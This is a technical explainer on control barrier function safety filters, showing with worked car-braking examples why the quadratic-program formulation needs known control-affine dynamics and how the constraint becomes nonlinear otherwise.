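# Why control barrier function quadratic programs need known control-affine dynamics

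## Safety filters, barrier functions and safety values

Control engineers use a control barrier function to keep a machine, such as a car or a walking robot, out of states that its designers regard as failures. The function assigns every state of the machine a number, which is negative in every failure state. As long as the controller keeps the number at zero or above, the machine does not fail. Engineers mostly use the function inside a safety filter, a program that sits between the controller responsible for the task and the motors or brakes. At every control cycle, the filter checks the controller's proposed action and, if it would endanger safety, substitutes the nearest acceptable one. In the standard design, the filter finds the substitute by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), credits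 the original idea to Wieland and colleagues and its refinement to Ames and colleagues.

### The system and its failures

The state x of a system is a list of variables that suffices to predict its behaviour. The action u, or control input, is whatever the controller can set at each cycle within the limits of the hardware. The dynamics are the rule by which state and action together determine what happens next. In continuous time this rule gives a rate of change, and much of the theory assumes that the rate has the form

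dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

in which the action enters linearly. Such dynamics are control-affine, and g(x) is the input matrix. In discrete time the rule is a next-state map F(x,u), which gives the state one time step after the controller applies u in x.

Take a car at distance d from a wall, driving towards it at speed v. Its state is the pair (d, v). Its action is the acceleration u, which can lie anywhere between −5 m/s² (full braking) and 5 m/s². The dynamics are

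dd/dt = −v and dv/dt = u,

so f is (−v, 0) and g is (0, 1): the action changes the speed directly and the distance only through the speed. If a digital controller holds each action for 0.1 seconds, the next distance is d − 0.1v − 0.005u and the next speed is v + 0.1u.

The designer also has to specify the failure set, which contains all states that the system must never enter. A margin ℓ(x) describes this set with one measured number that is negative exactly in those states. For the car, the margin is ℓ = d, since a negative distance means that the car has gone through the wall.

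Many authors write g for the margin, while control theorists have long written g for the input matrix. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the letter in both senses within one background section. To avoid confusion, from here on ℓ denotes the margin and g the input matrix.

### What a filter does for a learned policy

A task policy is the rule that picks an action in each state to get the job done. Engineers increasingly obtain it by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and adjusts the policy towards those that earn more reward. This procedure does not rule out a crash, either during or after learning. One common remedy is to limit the expected cost of failures. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object that a limit on an average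 still permits rare catastrophes on individual runs. For example, a car that hits the wall once in ten thousand drives may be well within the limit.

A safety filter instead checks each action the policy proposes and intervenes when that action would endanger safety. It can do this during training as well as in use. The policy can then explore freely, because the filter stops dangerous actions before they reach the machine.

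Oh and colleagues prove that this protection need not reduce performance if the filter is perfect, meaning that it leaves every safe action alone and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. If training also starts in states from which safety is possible, the system stays safe throughout, and the best policy learned with the filter performs as well as the best safe policy, because the filter only removes actions that no safe policy could have used. In their experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, they saw no violations during training, and final performance was at least as good as that of the unfiltered baselines. But the proof relies on a perfect filter, and Hsu and colleagues note that nobody can compute one in reasonable time for most robots of practical interest. Practical filters are therefore more cautious or less certain to keep the robot safe.

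### Safe sets and barrier functions

A state can be doomed without yet being a failure. At 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres to stop, so at 8 metres from the wall it has not crashed, but it will. A filter that waited for the margin to reach zero would be useless. It has to keep the system in a safe set: a set of states that contains no failures and that some policy can keep the system from ever leaving. Designers usually describe the set by a function h,

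S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}.

Finding a safe set is rarely hard, but finding one large enough for the car to be useful is. For example, all states in which the car is stopped in front of the wall form a safe set, because the car can stay parked.

The property of never leaving is forward invariance. Under a given controller, S is forward invariant if

x(0) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0.

This property makes it practical to require safety for all future time, because the filter only has to check at each moment that the system is not about to leave S, rather than check an infinite future, which is impossible.

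What should that check be? As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, recount, Nagumo showed in the 1940s that, for a smooth h whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, a set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease at the boundary. Some later methods required h never to decrease anywhere in the set. That is safe but far too strict, since a car under such a rule could never use up any of its spare distance. The modern definition lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. A function h is a control barrier function if in every state of S

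max over u of dh/dt ≥ −αh(x),

where u ranges over the allowed actions and the decay rate α is a positive number. (Ames and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero; multiplication by α is the simplest choice.) With α = 1 per second, h may fall at up to 5 m/s where it stands at 5 m, but at no more than 0.5 m/s where it stands at 0.5 m. A controller that always respects this limit keeps h(t) at or above h(0)e^(−αt), which never becomes negative, and S is therefore forward invariant.

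The definition requires only that a suitable action exist in every state. To check whether a particular action is suitable, one must compute dh/dt for that action. When the dynamics are known, one does this using two quantities called Lie derivatives.

### Why a quadratic program suits a control cycle

A quadratic program is the task of minimising a quadratic function of some unknowns under linear constraints. In a safety filter the unknown is the action and the function to minimise is its squared distance from the task action:

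minimise ½‖u − u_task‖² subject to aᵀu ≥ b.

Here a is a list of numbers, one per input, and b is a single number; both are constants while the filter solves the program for the current state. The constraint divides the possible actions along a flat boundary, and there is always exactly one closest point on the permitted side. If the task action already satisfies the constraint, the filter passes it through. If it does not, and there are no limits on the inputs, the answer is the perpendicular projection onto the boundary,

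u = u_task + a(b − aᵀu_task)/‖a‖²,

which takes a handful of multiplications. For the car, with its one input, the constraint can only be an upper or a lower bound on the acceleration.

Actuator limits make the problem a little harder. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, treat the case of one linear safety constraint and an upper and lower limit on each of n inputs. A permitted action exists exactly when aᵀu reaches b with every input set to whichever of its limits raises aᵀu the most. If one exists, their procedure moves from the task action towards those limits and reaches the exact optimum after at most 2n changes of direction, or n if the task action was within the limits. General-purpose solvers have no such bound. They stop when they meet a numerical tolerance, and when they fail it can be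 hard to tell whether the solver was inadequate or the actuators were too weak to meet the constraint.

The same authors point out that a bound on the number of steps does not bound the time, which also depends on the processor and the compiled code. But the measured times are short. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, ran a filter on an electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds. Using an explicit form of the quadratic program, the filter took 28.04 microseconds in the worst case. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) gives times for the whole filter step, including evaluating the dynamics and assembling the constraint. In the slowest of three test systems, a pendulum, the longest step took 13.0% of the cycle at 250 cycles per second and 52.2% at 1,000.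 The second figure leaves limited room for sensing and communication, which it excludes.

All of this speed and certainty rests on the constraint being linear in u.

### The safety value

There is no general method for finding a barrier function for an arbitrary machine. Reachability analysis, however, defines a safety value V(x) that works in theory for any system. V(x) is the smallest safety margin that will occur from state x if the controller takes the best possible actions. The controller can avoid failure exactly when V(x) ≥ 0, so the states that satisfy this condition form the largest safe set.

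For the car V has a simple formula. The best the car can do when approaching the wall is to brake fully and then stand still. From speed v this takes v/5 seconds and v²/10 metres, so

V = d − v²/10 for v ≥ 0,

the distance left after full braking. (If the car is already moving away from the wall, V is just d.) At d = 15 m and v = 10 m/s, the car stops after 2 seconds and 10 metres, and V = 5 m. At d = 8 m and the same speed V is −2 m, although the margin still reads 8 m.

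For most systems no such formula exists, but V satisfies an equation that a computer can work with. In discrete time this safety Bellman equation is

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(F(x,u))}.

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the worst margin after the best next action. Hsu and colleagues give a more general form that also takes a minimum over disturbances such as wind. The car example omits this minimum because it has no disturbances.

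The same reasoning yields a value for each action. The state-action safety value

Q(x,u) = min{ℓ(x), V(F(x,u))}

is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller applies u now and the best actions afterwards. The value of a state is that of its best action, V(x) = max over u of Q(x,u). For the car at 15 metres and 10 m/s, one step of 0.1 seconds gives:

| Action u | Next distance | Next speed | Q(x,u) |
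|---|---|---|---|
| −5 m/s² | 14.025 m | 9.5 m/s | 5.00 m |
| 0 m/s² | 14.000 m | 10.0 m/s | 4.00 m |
| 5 m/s² | 13.975 m | 10.5 m/s | 2.95 m |

Full braking preserves the whole 5-metre margin. Coasting for a tenth of a second reduces it by one metre, and full throttle reduces it by about two. All three actions are safe here because each leaves enough room to stop. At 10.5 metres and the same speed, braking preserves the remaining half metre, but coasting lowers the value to −0.5 m, and no later braking can prevent a crash.

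The table's speeds are multiples of 0.5 m/s, so a fully braking car comes to rest exactly at the end of a time step. At other speeds it would stop between two steps, and a value computed only from the sampled distances could overestimate the safety margin by up to about 6 millimetres. This error hardly matters for a car, but Hsu and colleagues warn that discrete-time safety does not automatically guarantee safety between steps.

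The simplest filter built on these values lets the task action through whenever the next state still has V ≥ 0, and otherwise applies the action with the highest Q. It interferes as little as possible, but at the last moment and with full force. Lidard and colleagues (2025), who designed a filter to assist human drivers in a racing simulator, argue in *Safety with Agency* that such sudden overrides can surprise drivers and weaken their sense of control. A barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently, and V can often serve as one. Hsu and colleagues note that when V is continuously differentiable, it is a valid control barrier function for the largest safe set. The car's V meets this condition. It does not fall under full braking, so wherever V ≥ 0 there is an action that satisfies the barrier condition. Ames and colleagues construct the same kind of function by fixing an evasive manoeuvre,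 such as hard braking, and taking h as the smallest margin that occurs during it.

The classical method for computing V solves the equation on a grid of states whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which in practice limits it to about six variables. For larger systems, researchers train a neural network, called a safety critic, to approximate V or Q from experience. They usually add a discount factor to the equation because, as *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains, the undiscounted version does not give learning a reliable target. This training needs only a simulator or a physical machine that returns the next state, so an engineer may get a good estimate of V for a robot even if nobody has written down its equations of motion.

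However, both h and V are functions of the state, while a filter is used to check actions. What must its designer know, besides h or V, to decide whether a given action is safe?

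## How known control-affine dynamics turn the barrier condition into a linear constraint

The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall, so to check an action, a filter must compute how fast h would change under it. When the dynamics are known and control-affine, this rate of change is a linear function of the action, and the filter can compute the coefficients before evaluating any action.

### Why the condition keeps h nonnegative

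The exponential lower bound on h follows in two steps from the barrier condition, which requires that at every moment

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate the product:

d/dt [e^(αt)h] = e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0.

The product never falls below its starting value h(0), and dividing by e^(αt) gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

This argument compares h with the solution of dh/dt = −αh, which is the fastest fall the condition allows. With α = 1 per second and h starting at 5 m, h is still at least about 1.8 m after one second and about 0.7 m after two. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) uses the same kind of argument for barrier functions that grow to infinity at the edge of the safe set, and Nagumo's theorem for functions that, like h, reach zero there.

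So far the argument has assumed only that h has a time derivative along the path and that the inequality holds at every moment. It has not used the dynamics.

If h starts below zero, the same inequality makes it rise towards zero. In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues count this as a practical benefit, since noise or modelling errors may push a real system slightly out of the safe set. It helps only if some allowed action satisfies the inequality there, and for the car none does. At 8 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, h is −2 m and would have to rise at 2 m/s, but full braking only holds it constant. Oh and colleagues argue more generally that no controller can guarantee safety outside the largest safe set, so being driven back towards that set has little value.

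### The chain rule and the Lie derivatives

Since h depends on time only through the state, the chain rule gives

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · dx/dt,

where the gradient ∇h lists the slope of h in each state variable. This step requires a differentiable h, and the filter needs the value of the gradient at the current state. If h has a formula, the gradient is easy to obtain. If h comes from simulating an evasive manoeuvre, the designer has to approximate the gradient numerically as well, which Ames and colleagues warn becomes hard as the number of state variables grows.

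Now insert the control-affine dynamics dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u:

dh/dt = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u.

The two products are the Lie derivatives of h. L_f h is a single number, the rate at which h would change if the action were zero. L_g h is a row of numbers, one per input, each giving the effect of one unit of that input on the rate. This step uses the values of f and g at the current state. It also relies on the dynamics being linear in u, since otherwise u would not factor out of the product.

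For the car, take h to be the safety value, d − v²/10. Its gradient is (1, −v/5). With f = (−v, 0) and g = (0, 1),

L_f h = −v and L_g h = −v/5.

At d = 15 m and v = 10 m/s these are −10 and −2, so

dh/dt = −10 − 2u.

Coasting lets h fall at 10 m/s, or one metre in a tenth of a second. Full braking holds h constant, and full throttle makes it fall at 20 m/s.

If the obstacle moves, h also depends on the obstacle's position, and the chain rule adds a third term, the gradient of h with respect to that position times the obstacle's velocity. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) includes this term in its constraint. The term does not contain u, so the constraint stays linear in u, but computing it requires the obstacle's velocity.

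### The half-space and the quadratic program

Putting the expression for dh/dt into the barrier condition gives

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + αh(x) ≥ 0.

When the filter computes u, the state is fixed, so L_f h, L_g h and αh are constants and the only unknown is u, which appears linearly. The inequality therefore has the form aᵀu ≥ b that a quadratic program needs, with a = (L_g h)ᵀ and b = −L_f h − αh. It restricts u to a half-space, which is one side of a point for one input, of a line for two inputs and of a plane for three.

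Neither h nor the dynamics has to be linear in the state. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) notes that barrier constraints are linear in the control but generally nonlinear in the state. The car's constraint contains v², for example, but when the measured speed is 10 m/s, v² is the constant 100.

For the car at 15 metres and 10 m/s, with α = 1, the constraint is

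−10 − 2u + 5 ≥ 0, so u ≤ −2.5 m/s².

For any forward speed, the same calculation gives

u ≤ −5 + 5αh/v.

The bound is full braking plus an allowance that shrinks as h decreases, and for h ≥ 0 it never requires more braking than the brakes can deliver. The decay rate α sets the size of the allowance, so at the same state α = 0.5 would require braking at 3.75 m/s² and α = 2 would permit coasting. With α = 1 and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter begins to correct a task action of +1 m/s² at 22 metres from the wall. A filter that acts only when the next state would be unsafe allows the same action until about 11 metres.

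Together with the aim of staying as close as possible to the task action, this constraint gives the CBF-QP:

minimise ½‖u − u_task‖² subject to L_f h + L_g h u + αh ≥ 0.

Without input limits, the solution is again the projection onto the boundary of the half-space. To write it in terms of the Lie derivatives, let s be the left side of the constraint at the task action:

s = L_f h + L_g h u_task + αh.

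If s ≥ 0, the filter leaves the task action alone. If s < 0, the shortest correction points along L_g h and brings the left side to exactly zero, so

u = u_task − s(L_g h)ᵀ/‖L_g h‖².

For the car and a task action of +1 m/s², s is −10 − 2 + 5 = −7. The correction is −3.5 m/s², so the filter applies −2.5 m/s². If the task policy keeps outputting +1 m/s², the filter holds dh/dt at exactly −h, and the car keeps braking as it approaches the wall and never touches it.

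The formula divides by ‖L_g h‖², so L_g h must be nonzero. It also ignores actuator limits. With a single input, clipping the result to the limits still satisfies the safety constraint, as long as some action within the limits does. With several inputs, clipping can violate the constraint. For example, suppose two inputs are each limited to ±1.5, the task action is (0, 0) and the constraint is u₁ + 2u₂ ≥ 4. The formula gives (0.8, 1.6). Clipping the second input to 1.5 reduces u₁ + 2u₂ to 3.8, which violates the constraint. The procedure of Autenrieb and colleagues finds the true optimum, (1, 1.5).

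A barrier function for a second obstacle adds a second half-space to the same program. Earlier authors worked out the closed-form solution for one or two constraints, and *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* extends it to any number. The extension assumes that all the half-spaces share a point and that the constraints active at the solution are linearly independent.

### What linearity provides and what knowledge provides

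Control-affine dynamics make the barrier constraint linear in the action, and knowing f and g gives its coefficients. For barrier constraints built from safety values, Oh and colleagues explain that evaluating the constraint during operation requires known dynamics and the derivatives of the value, while affine dynamics allow the filter to use a quadratic program. Long, Dhiman and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints*, also attribute the quadratic program to linearity in the control input, and add that most work assumes complete knowledge of the dynamics as well.

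A designer can have the first without the second. Suppose an engineer knows that the car obeys dv/dt = ku but does not know the brake gain k. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, the constraint is

−10 − 2ku + 5 ≥ 0.

For every positive k this is still an upper bound on u, but the engineer cannot calculate the bound without knowing k. It is −2.5 if k = 1 and about −3.1 if k = 0.8. A filter designed for k = 1 would set u to −2.5 even if the true gain were 0.8. In that case h would fall at 6 m/s, but the condition allows at most 5 m/s.

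How much knowledge a realistic filter needs is clear from the adaptive cruise control example of Ames and colleagues (2016). A car of mass M follows another at distance D, and the action is the force at the wheels. The speed v changes at the rate (u − F_r)/M, where F_r is a drag force with three empirically determined coefficients. The safety rule is a headway of at least 1.8 seconds, so h = D − 1.8v. The chain rule gives

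L_f h = v_lead − v + 1.8F_r/M and L_g h = −1.8/M.

The filter therefore needs the car's mass, its drag coefficients and the speed of the car ahead to compute one linear inequality. The simulated car weighs 1,650 kg, and the weight of a few passengers would change both Lie derivatives.

The distinction also matters when learning the dynamics from data. In *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020) learn f and g as separate terms rather than learning the rate of change as one unknown function of state and action, partly because keeping them separate leaves the barrier condition linear in u.

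A designer may instead know the dynamics exactly but find that they are not control-affine. The chain rule still gives dh/dt for any proposed action, so the filter can check whether that action is permitted. But the permitted actions need not form a half-space, and finding the one closest to the proposed action may no longer be a quadratic program.

### When the action drops out

A designer may wonder whether the margin d could serve as h without the braking distance. With h = d the gradient is (1, 0), and

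L_f h = −v and L_g h = 0.

The constraint becomes −v + αd ≥ 0, which does not contain the action. At 15 metres and 10 m/s it is 5 ≥ 0, so the filter allows every action, including full throttle. At 8 metres and the same speed it is −2 ≥ 0, which no action can satisfy. As Ames and colleagues (2016) note, when L_g h is zero, as it is here, the set of permitted actions is either the whole input set or empty.

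The filter can switch from one case to the other too late. Suppose the car is 15 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s when the task policy commands an acceleration of +1 m/s². The filter leaves this command unchanged for 0.45 seconds. By then the car is about 10.4 metres from the wall and moving at 10.4 m/s, and it needs 10.9 metres to stop.

The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate h with respect to time before the input appears. The first derivative of d is −v and the second is −u, so d has relative degree two. The function d − v²/10 has relative degree one as long as the car is moving forward, because it contains the speed, which the action changes directly. Ames and colleagues write in their 2019 overview that most safety constraints for robots do not have relative degree one. Their example is a robot walking on stepping stones, where the constraints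 on the position of the swinging foot have relative degree two.

One solution is to include speed in h. For lane keeping, Ames and colleagues (2016) calculate how far a car would drift sideways before the largest allowed lateral acceleration stopped the drift, then subtract that distance from the remaining room. The result has the same form as the car's d − v²/10. In their simulations, the car stayed within 0.9 metres of the lane's centre, and its lateral acceleration stayed below 0.3 g.

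The other common solution, the exponential control barrier function, keeps the original h and applies the decay condition twice. For h = d, define

ν = dh/dt + p₁h = −v + p₁d,

with p₁ a positive number, and require dν/dt ≥ −p₂ν. If ν starts nonnegative, the comparison argument keeps it so. Then dh/dt ≥ −p₁h, and a second use of the same argument keeps h nonnegative. Since dν/dt = −u − p₁v, the action is back in the constraint, and it enters linearly. With p₁ = p₂ = 1 the constraint is

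u ≤ d − 2v,

which at 15 metres and 10 m/s demands −5 m/s², exactly full braking. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) shows that a filter built on repeated conditions of this kind can still have a closed form.

The second approach does not account for actuator limits. At 15 metres and 12 m/s, the constraint requires −9 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver, even though the car could still stop with 0.6 metres to spare. Changing p₁ and p₂ would move the problem to other states. Ames and colleagues wrote in 2016 that designing barrier functions for higher relative degree under input limits was an open question.

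### The safety theorem and its conditions

In the version of the 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues, the main theorem says the following. Let h be a continuously differentiable control barrier function on a region containing the safe set S, and let its gradient not vanish on the boundary of S. Then any Lipschitz continuous controller whose actions satisfy

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + αh(x) ≥ 0

makes S forward invariant. (A controller is Lipschitz continuous if a small change in the state changes the action by at most a fixed multiple of that change.)

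Ames and colleagues add that the original statement of the theorem omitted the gradient condition, which the proof needs because it uses Nagumo's theorem. If the limit is −αh and the system starts at h > 0, the exponential bound is enough, since the system never reaches the boundary. The gradient condition matters when the system starts on the boundary or when the limit takes another form.

Conversely, if S is closed and bounded, the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary of S, and some controller keeps the system in S, then h is a control barrier function for some limit on how fast h may decrease. So under these assumptions, requiring the condition throughout S rather than only at the boundary does not rule out any safe set.

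The theorem assumes that h is a valid barrier function under the real input limits. Suppose the designer of the car's filter believes that the brakes deliver 10 m/s² and uses h = d − v²/20. At 9 metres and 10 m/s, h is 4 m, although the car can no longer stop in time. The constraint requires braking at 6 m/s² or more, but the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s². The quadratic program therefore has no solution, even though the constraint is still linear, because h is not valid under the real limits.

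Ames and colleagues (2016) encountered a milder version of this in their cruise control simulations. Their first program, which had no force limit, kept the headway but commanded accelerations and decelerations beyond typical comfort limits. They then derived barrier functions that account for a maximum deceleration of a quarter of g, and added force limits to the program. The car braked earlier and satisfied both the headway and the force limits.

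The comparison argument also relies on the system following a well-defined path, which a controller may not produce if its action jumps from one state to the next. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the quadratic program yields a Lipschitz continuous controller, mainly that L_g h does not vanish. Switching between passing the task action through and correcting it does not cause a jump, because the correction grows from zero. But the task action must be regular too. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) assumes a locally Lipschitz task controller, and a policy that switches abruptly between accelerating and braking does not satisfy this assumption.

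The car violates the condition on L_g h when it stands still, because −v/5 is then zero. This is harmless in front of the wall, where the constraint becomes αd ≥ 0 and the filter passes the task action without dividing by zero. The exception is a stopped car that touches the wall. On the edge of the safe set, the filter requires full braking at any speed above zero, however low, but once the car is stopped at the wall it allows any action. A car that starts with h > 0 never reaches that state, because h stays positive. *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* (2023) gives an example with the same kind of dynamics, position and speed under a commanded acceleration, in which the smallest safe action stays bounded but jumps.

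Ames and colleagues (2016) said they could no longer guarantee Lipschitz continuity once they added input limits to their program. *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity* (2025) restores the property without special assumptions about the constraint matrices by replacing the quadratic program with a second-order cone program, a more general kind of convex problem.

Finally, the theorem requires an exact model and a controller that enforces the inequality at every instant. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023) observe in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* that such guarantees typically assume perfect knowledge of the dynamics, which engineers do not necessarily have. As Dhiman and colleagues remark, no computer solves the program infinitely fast. A real filter therefore holds each action for some interval,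 and the guarantee carries over only if the intervals are short enough.

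## Where the constraint stops being linear although the dynamics are known

Even when the dynamics are known exactly, the barrier constraint is nonlinear in the action if the action enters the dynamics nonlinearly. It is usually nonlinear too when the filter imposes the barrier condition on the next state rather than on a derivative.

### Inputs that enter nonlinearly

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, defend the control-affine assumption on the ground that forces and torques drive many machines, and the equations of mechanics make these enter linearly. Models of vehicles often use other inputs. The kinematic bicycle model, which reduces a car to one front and one rear wheel, takes the steering angle δ of the front wheel as an input. The heading θ then changes at the rate

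dθ/dt = (v/L) tan δ,

where L is the distance between the axles. Xiao, Allen and Rus (2023), in *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions*, derive the barrier constraint for this model and a round obstacle. The inputs first appear in the second derivative of the distance, so they apply the decay condition twice and obtain a constraint of the form

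p tan δ + q a + r ≥ 0,

where a is the acceleration and p, q and r are constants at the current state. In the plane of δ and a, the boundary of the permitted set is a tangent curve instead of a straight line. The curve bends one way for left turns and the other way for right turns. Over a range that includes both, the permitted set is therefore not even convex, meaning that a straight segment between two permitted actions can pass through forbidden ones. The filter has to solve a nonlinear program at every step, which Xiao and colleagues describe as hard and inefficient.

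The tangent is a mild case, since it is almost straight for small angles. For a worse one, let the car drive at a constant 10 m/s while the controller sets only its direction of travel φ, measured from the straight line to the wall. The distance changes at the rate −10 cos φ. With h = d and α = 1, the barrier condition is

−10 cos φ + d ≥ 0.

At 5 metres this requires cos φ ≤ 0.5, so the car must turn at least 60° to the left or right. The permitted set has two separate pieces, with the straight course midway between them. If the task action is φ = 0, both edges are equally close. If it alternates between 1° left and 1° right, the closest permitted action jumps between 60° left and 60° right. If the permitted set were a half-space, the closest permitted action would change continuously with the task action.

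### Changing the input variable

A simple change of input makes the bicycle model control-affine. With w = tan δ as the input, the heading changes at the rate (v/L)w. *Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (2025) and *VertexCBF* (2026) both make this substitution. Once the filter has found w, it recovers the steering angle as arctan w.

The substitution changes what the filter minimises. Xiao and colleagues object that the designer wants to keep the change in δ small, and that a cost written in δ becomes nonlinear in w. This makes no difference when steering is the only input, because w increases with δ, so the closest permitted w gives the closest permitted δ. It matters when the filter can also brake. A correction from 0° to 5° changes tan δ by 0.087, while one from 30° to 35° changes it by 0.123. The second correction adds almost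 twice as much to the squared cost, so the filter will rely more on braking in a sharp turn.

Substituting a new input also changes the input limits. *VertexCBF* limits tan δ to ±0.3, which corresponds to steering angles of ±16.7°. This conversion is simple because an interval of angles becomes an interval of tangents. For the car that sets only its direction, the natural new inputs are the components of its velocity towards the wall and along it. The constraint at 5 metres then becomes a half-plane, in which the component towards the wall is at most 5 m/s. But the constant speed of 10 m/s confines the two components to a circle, which is not a convex set, so the substitution only moves the difficulty from the safety constraint to the input limits.

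Some dynamics do not allow a substitution. Xiao and colleagues mention quadrotors, whose dynamics may contain both an input and its square, so no single new variable makes both terms linear.

Other papers approximate the dynamics to make the constraint linear in the input. In a bicycle model that follows the car's centre of mass, the direction of motion differs from the heading by the slip angle β, which depends on the steering angle. *Rule-Based Safety-Critical Control Design using Control Barrier Functions* (2021) takes β as the input and replaces cos β by 1 and sin β by β, and *Beyond Collision Cones* (2025) also assumes a small slip angle. If the centre of mass lies midway between the axles, a steering angle of 30° gives a slip angle of about 16°, and replacing cos β by 1 introduces a 4% error. The quadratic program is exact for the approximate model, but its guarantee does not automatically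 carry over to the original one.

### Treating the rate of the action as the input

The other repair keeps the dynamics dx/dt = f(x,u) as they are and adds the action to the state. The filter no longer sets u. It sets the rate w at which u changes:

du/dt = w.

However complicated f(x,u) may be, w enters the enlarged system linearly. Ames, Notomista and colleagues (2020), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions for Dynamically Defined Control Laws*, build a safety filter on this idea. Their barrier function h(x,u) depends on both state and action, and the constraint becomes

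(∂h/∂x) f(x,u) + (∂h/∂u) w + αh(x,u) ≥ 0.

At a given moment x and u are both known, so this inequality is linear in w. The filter solves a quadratic program that finds the smallest change to the planned rate, rather than the smallest change to the action.

A barrier function of the state alone will not do, because ∂h/∂u is then zero and w drops out. The relative degree has risen by one. From an existing h(x), Ames and colleagues construct

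h_e(x,u) = dh/dt + αh(x),

which is nonnegative exactly when the current action satisfies the original barrier condition. As with the exponential control barrier function, keeping h_e nonnegative keeps h nonnegative, provided that both start that way. The filter cannot rescue a system whose first action already violates the condition, since it can only change the action gradually.

Whether h_e is a valid barrier function is a separate question, and the car that sets its direction shows how it can fail. There h_e = d − 10 cos φ. If the filter sets the turning rate w and uses a decay rate of 1 for h_e as well, the constraint is

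10 sin φ · w − 10 cos φ + (d − 10 cos φ) ≥ 0.

At 15 metres and φ = 0, h_e is 5, so the original condition holds. But sin φ is zero, so w drops out and the constraint becomes −5 ≥ 0. No turning rate satisfies it, although the car has room to turn either way. The designer would have to find another barrier function. Ames and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring, in their definition of an integral control barrier function, that the constraint hold regardless of w wherever ∂h/∂u is zero.

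Actuator limits also become harder to handle. Since u is now part of the state, a limit on it needs its own barrier function, and the quadratic program has to satisfy both constraints at once. Ames and colleagues assume that it can and leave to future work the question of when it can. In their simulation, a car with a desired speed of 24 m/s follows one travelling at 14 m/s and satisfies both the distance rule and the force limit. That car's dynamics are already control-affine, however, so the simulation shows how the method handles input limits but provides little evidence about nonlinear inputs.

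*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Xu, Che and Alrifaee, 2025) describes a filter for road boundaries. It uses a bicycle model in which the steering angle is a state, and acceleration and steering rate are the inputs. Both inputs first appear in the second derivative of the distance to the road edge. The resulting quadratic program ran at up to 40 cycles per second in simulation. The steering rate appears in the second derivative because the model includes the slip angle, so a change in steering immediately alters the direction of motion. Without slip, as in the model of Xiao and colleagues, the second derivative contains the acceleration, but the steering rate appears only in the third. A filter built on the second derivative could then brake but not steer.

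Xiao and colleagues add that no standard procedure exists for choosing the extra dynamics of the action. They train a neural network to propose du/dt, then correct its output with a quadratic program.

### Conditions on the next state

Computers act in steps, so it seems natural to state the barrier condition in steps as well. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, did this for a walking robot among moving obstacles. The discrete-time barrier condition is

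h(F(x,u)) ≥ γh(x),

where the retention factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, is the fraction of h that must remain after one step. If the condition holds at every step, h is at least γᵏh(0) after k steps and never becomes negative. The argument needs no derivative of h and no particular form of F. It also fits the continuous-time condition: a quantity that falls at the fastest rate allowed by α retains the fraction e^(−αΔt) after a step of length Δt, as Oh and colleagues show in a more general form. For α = 1 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the fraction is 0.905.

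The continuous-time constraint uses only the gradient of h at the current state, so the curvature of h doesn't affect it. In discrete time, the filter evaluates h at the next state, which depends on u, so curvature in h can make the constraint nonlinear in u. Agrawal and Sreenath conclude that the filter must solve a nonlinear program, which under certain conditions reduces to a quadratic program with quadratic constraints.

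For the car at 15 metres and 10 m/s, with V as the barrier function and steps of 0.1 seconds, the next distance is 14 − 0.005u and the next speed is 10 + 0.1u. Hence

V(F(x,u)) = 14 − 0.005u − (10 + 0.1u)²/10 = 4 − 0.205u − 0.001u².

The next state is linear in u, but V squares the speed. With γ = 0.9 the value must stay at or above 4.5, which gives

u² + 205u + 500 ≤ 0.

The constraint holds for u between about −202.5 and −2.47 m/s². The brakes cannot come close to the lower limit, so the filter only has to enforce u ≤ −2.47. Dropping the small quadratic term would give u ≤ −2.44 and leave V about 6 millimetres below the required 4.5 m.

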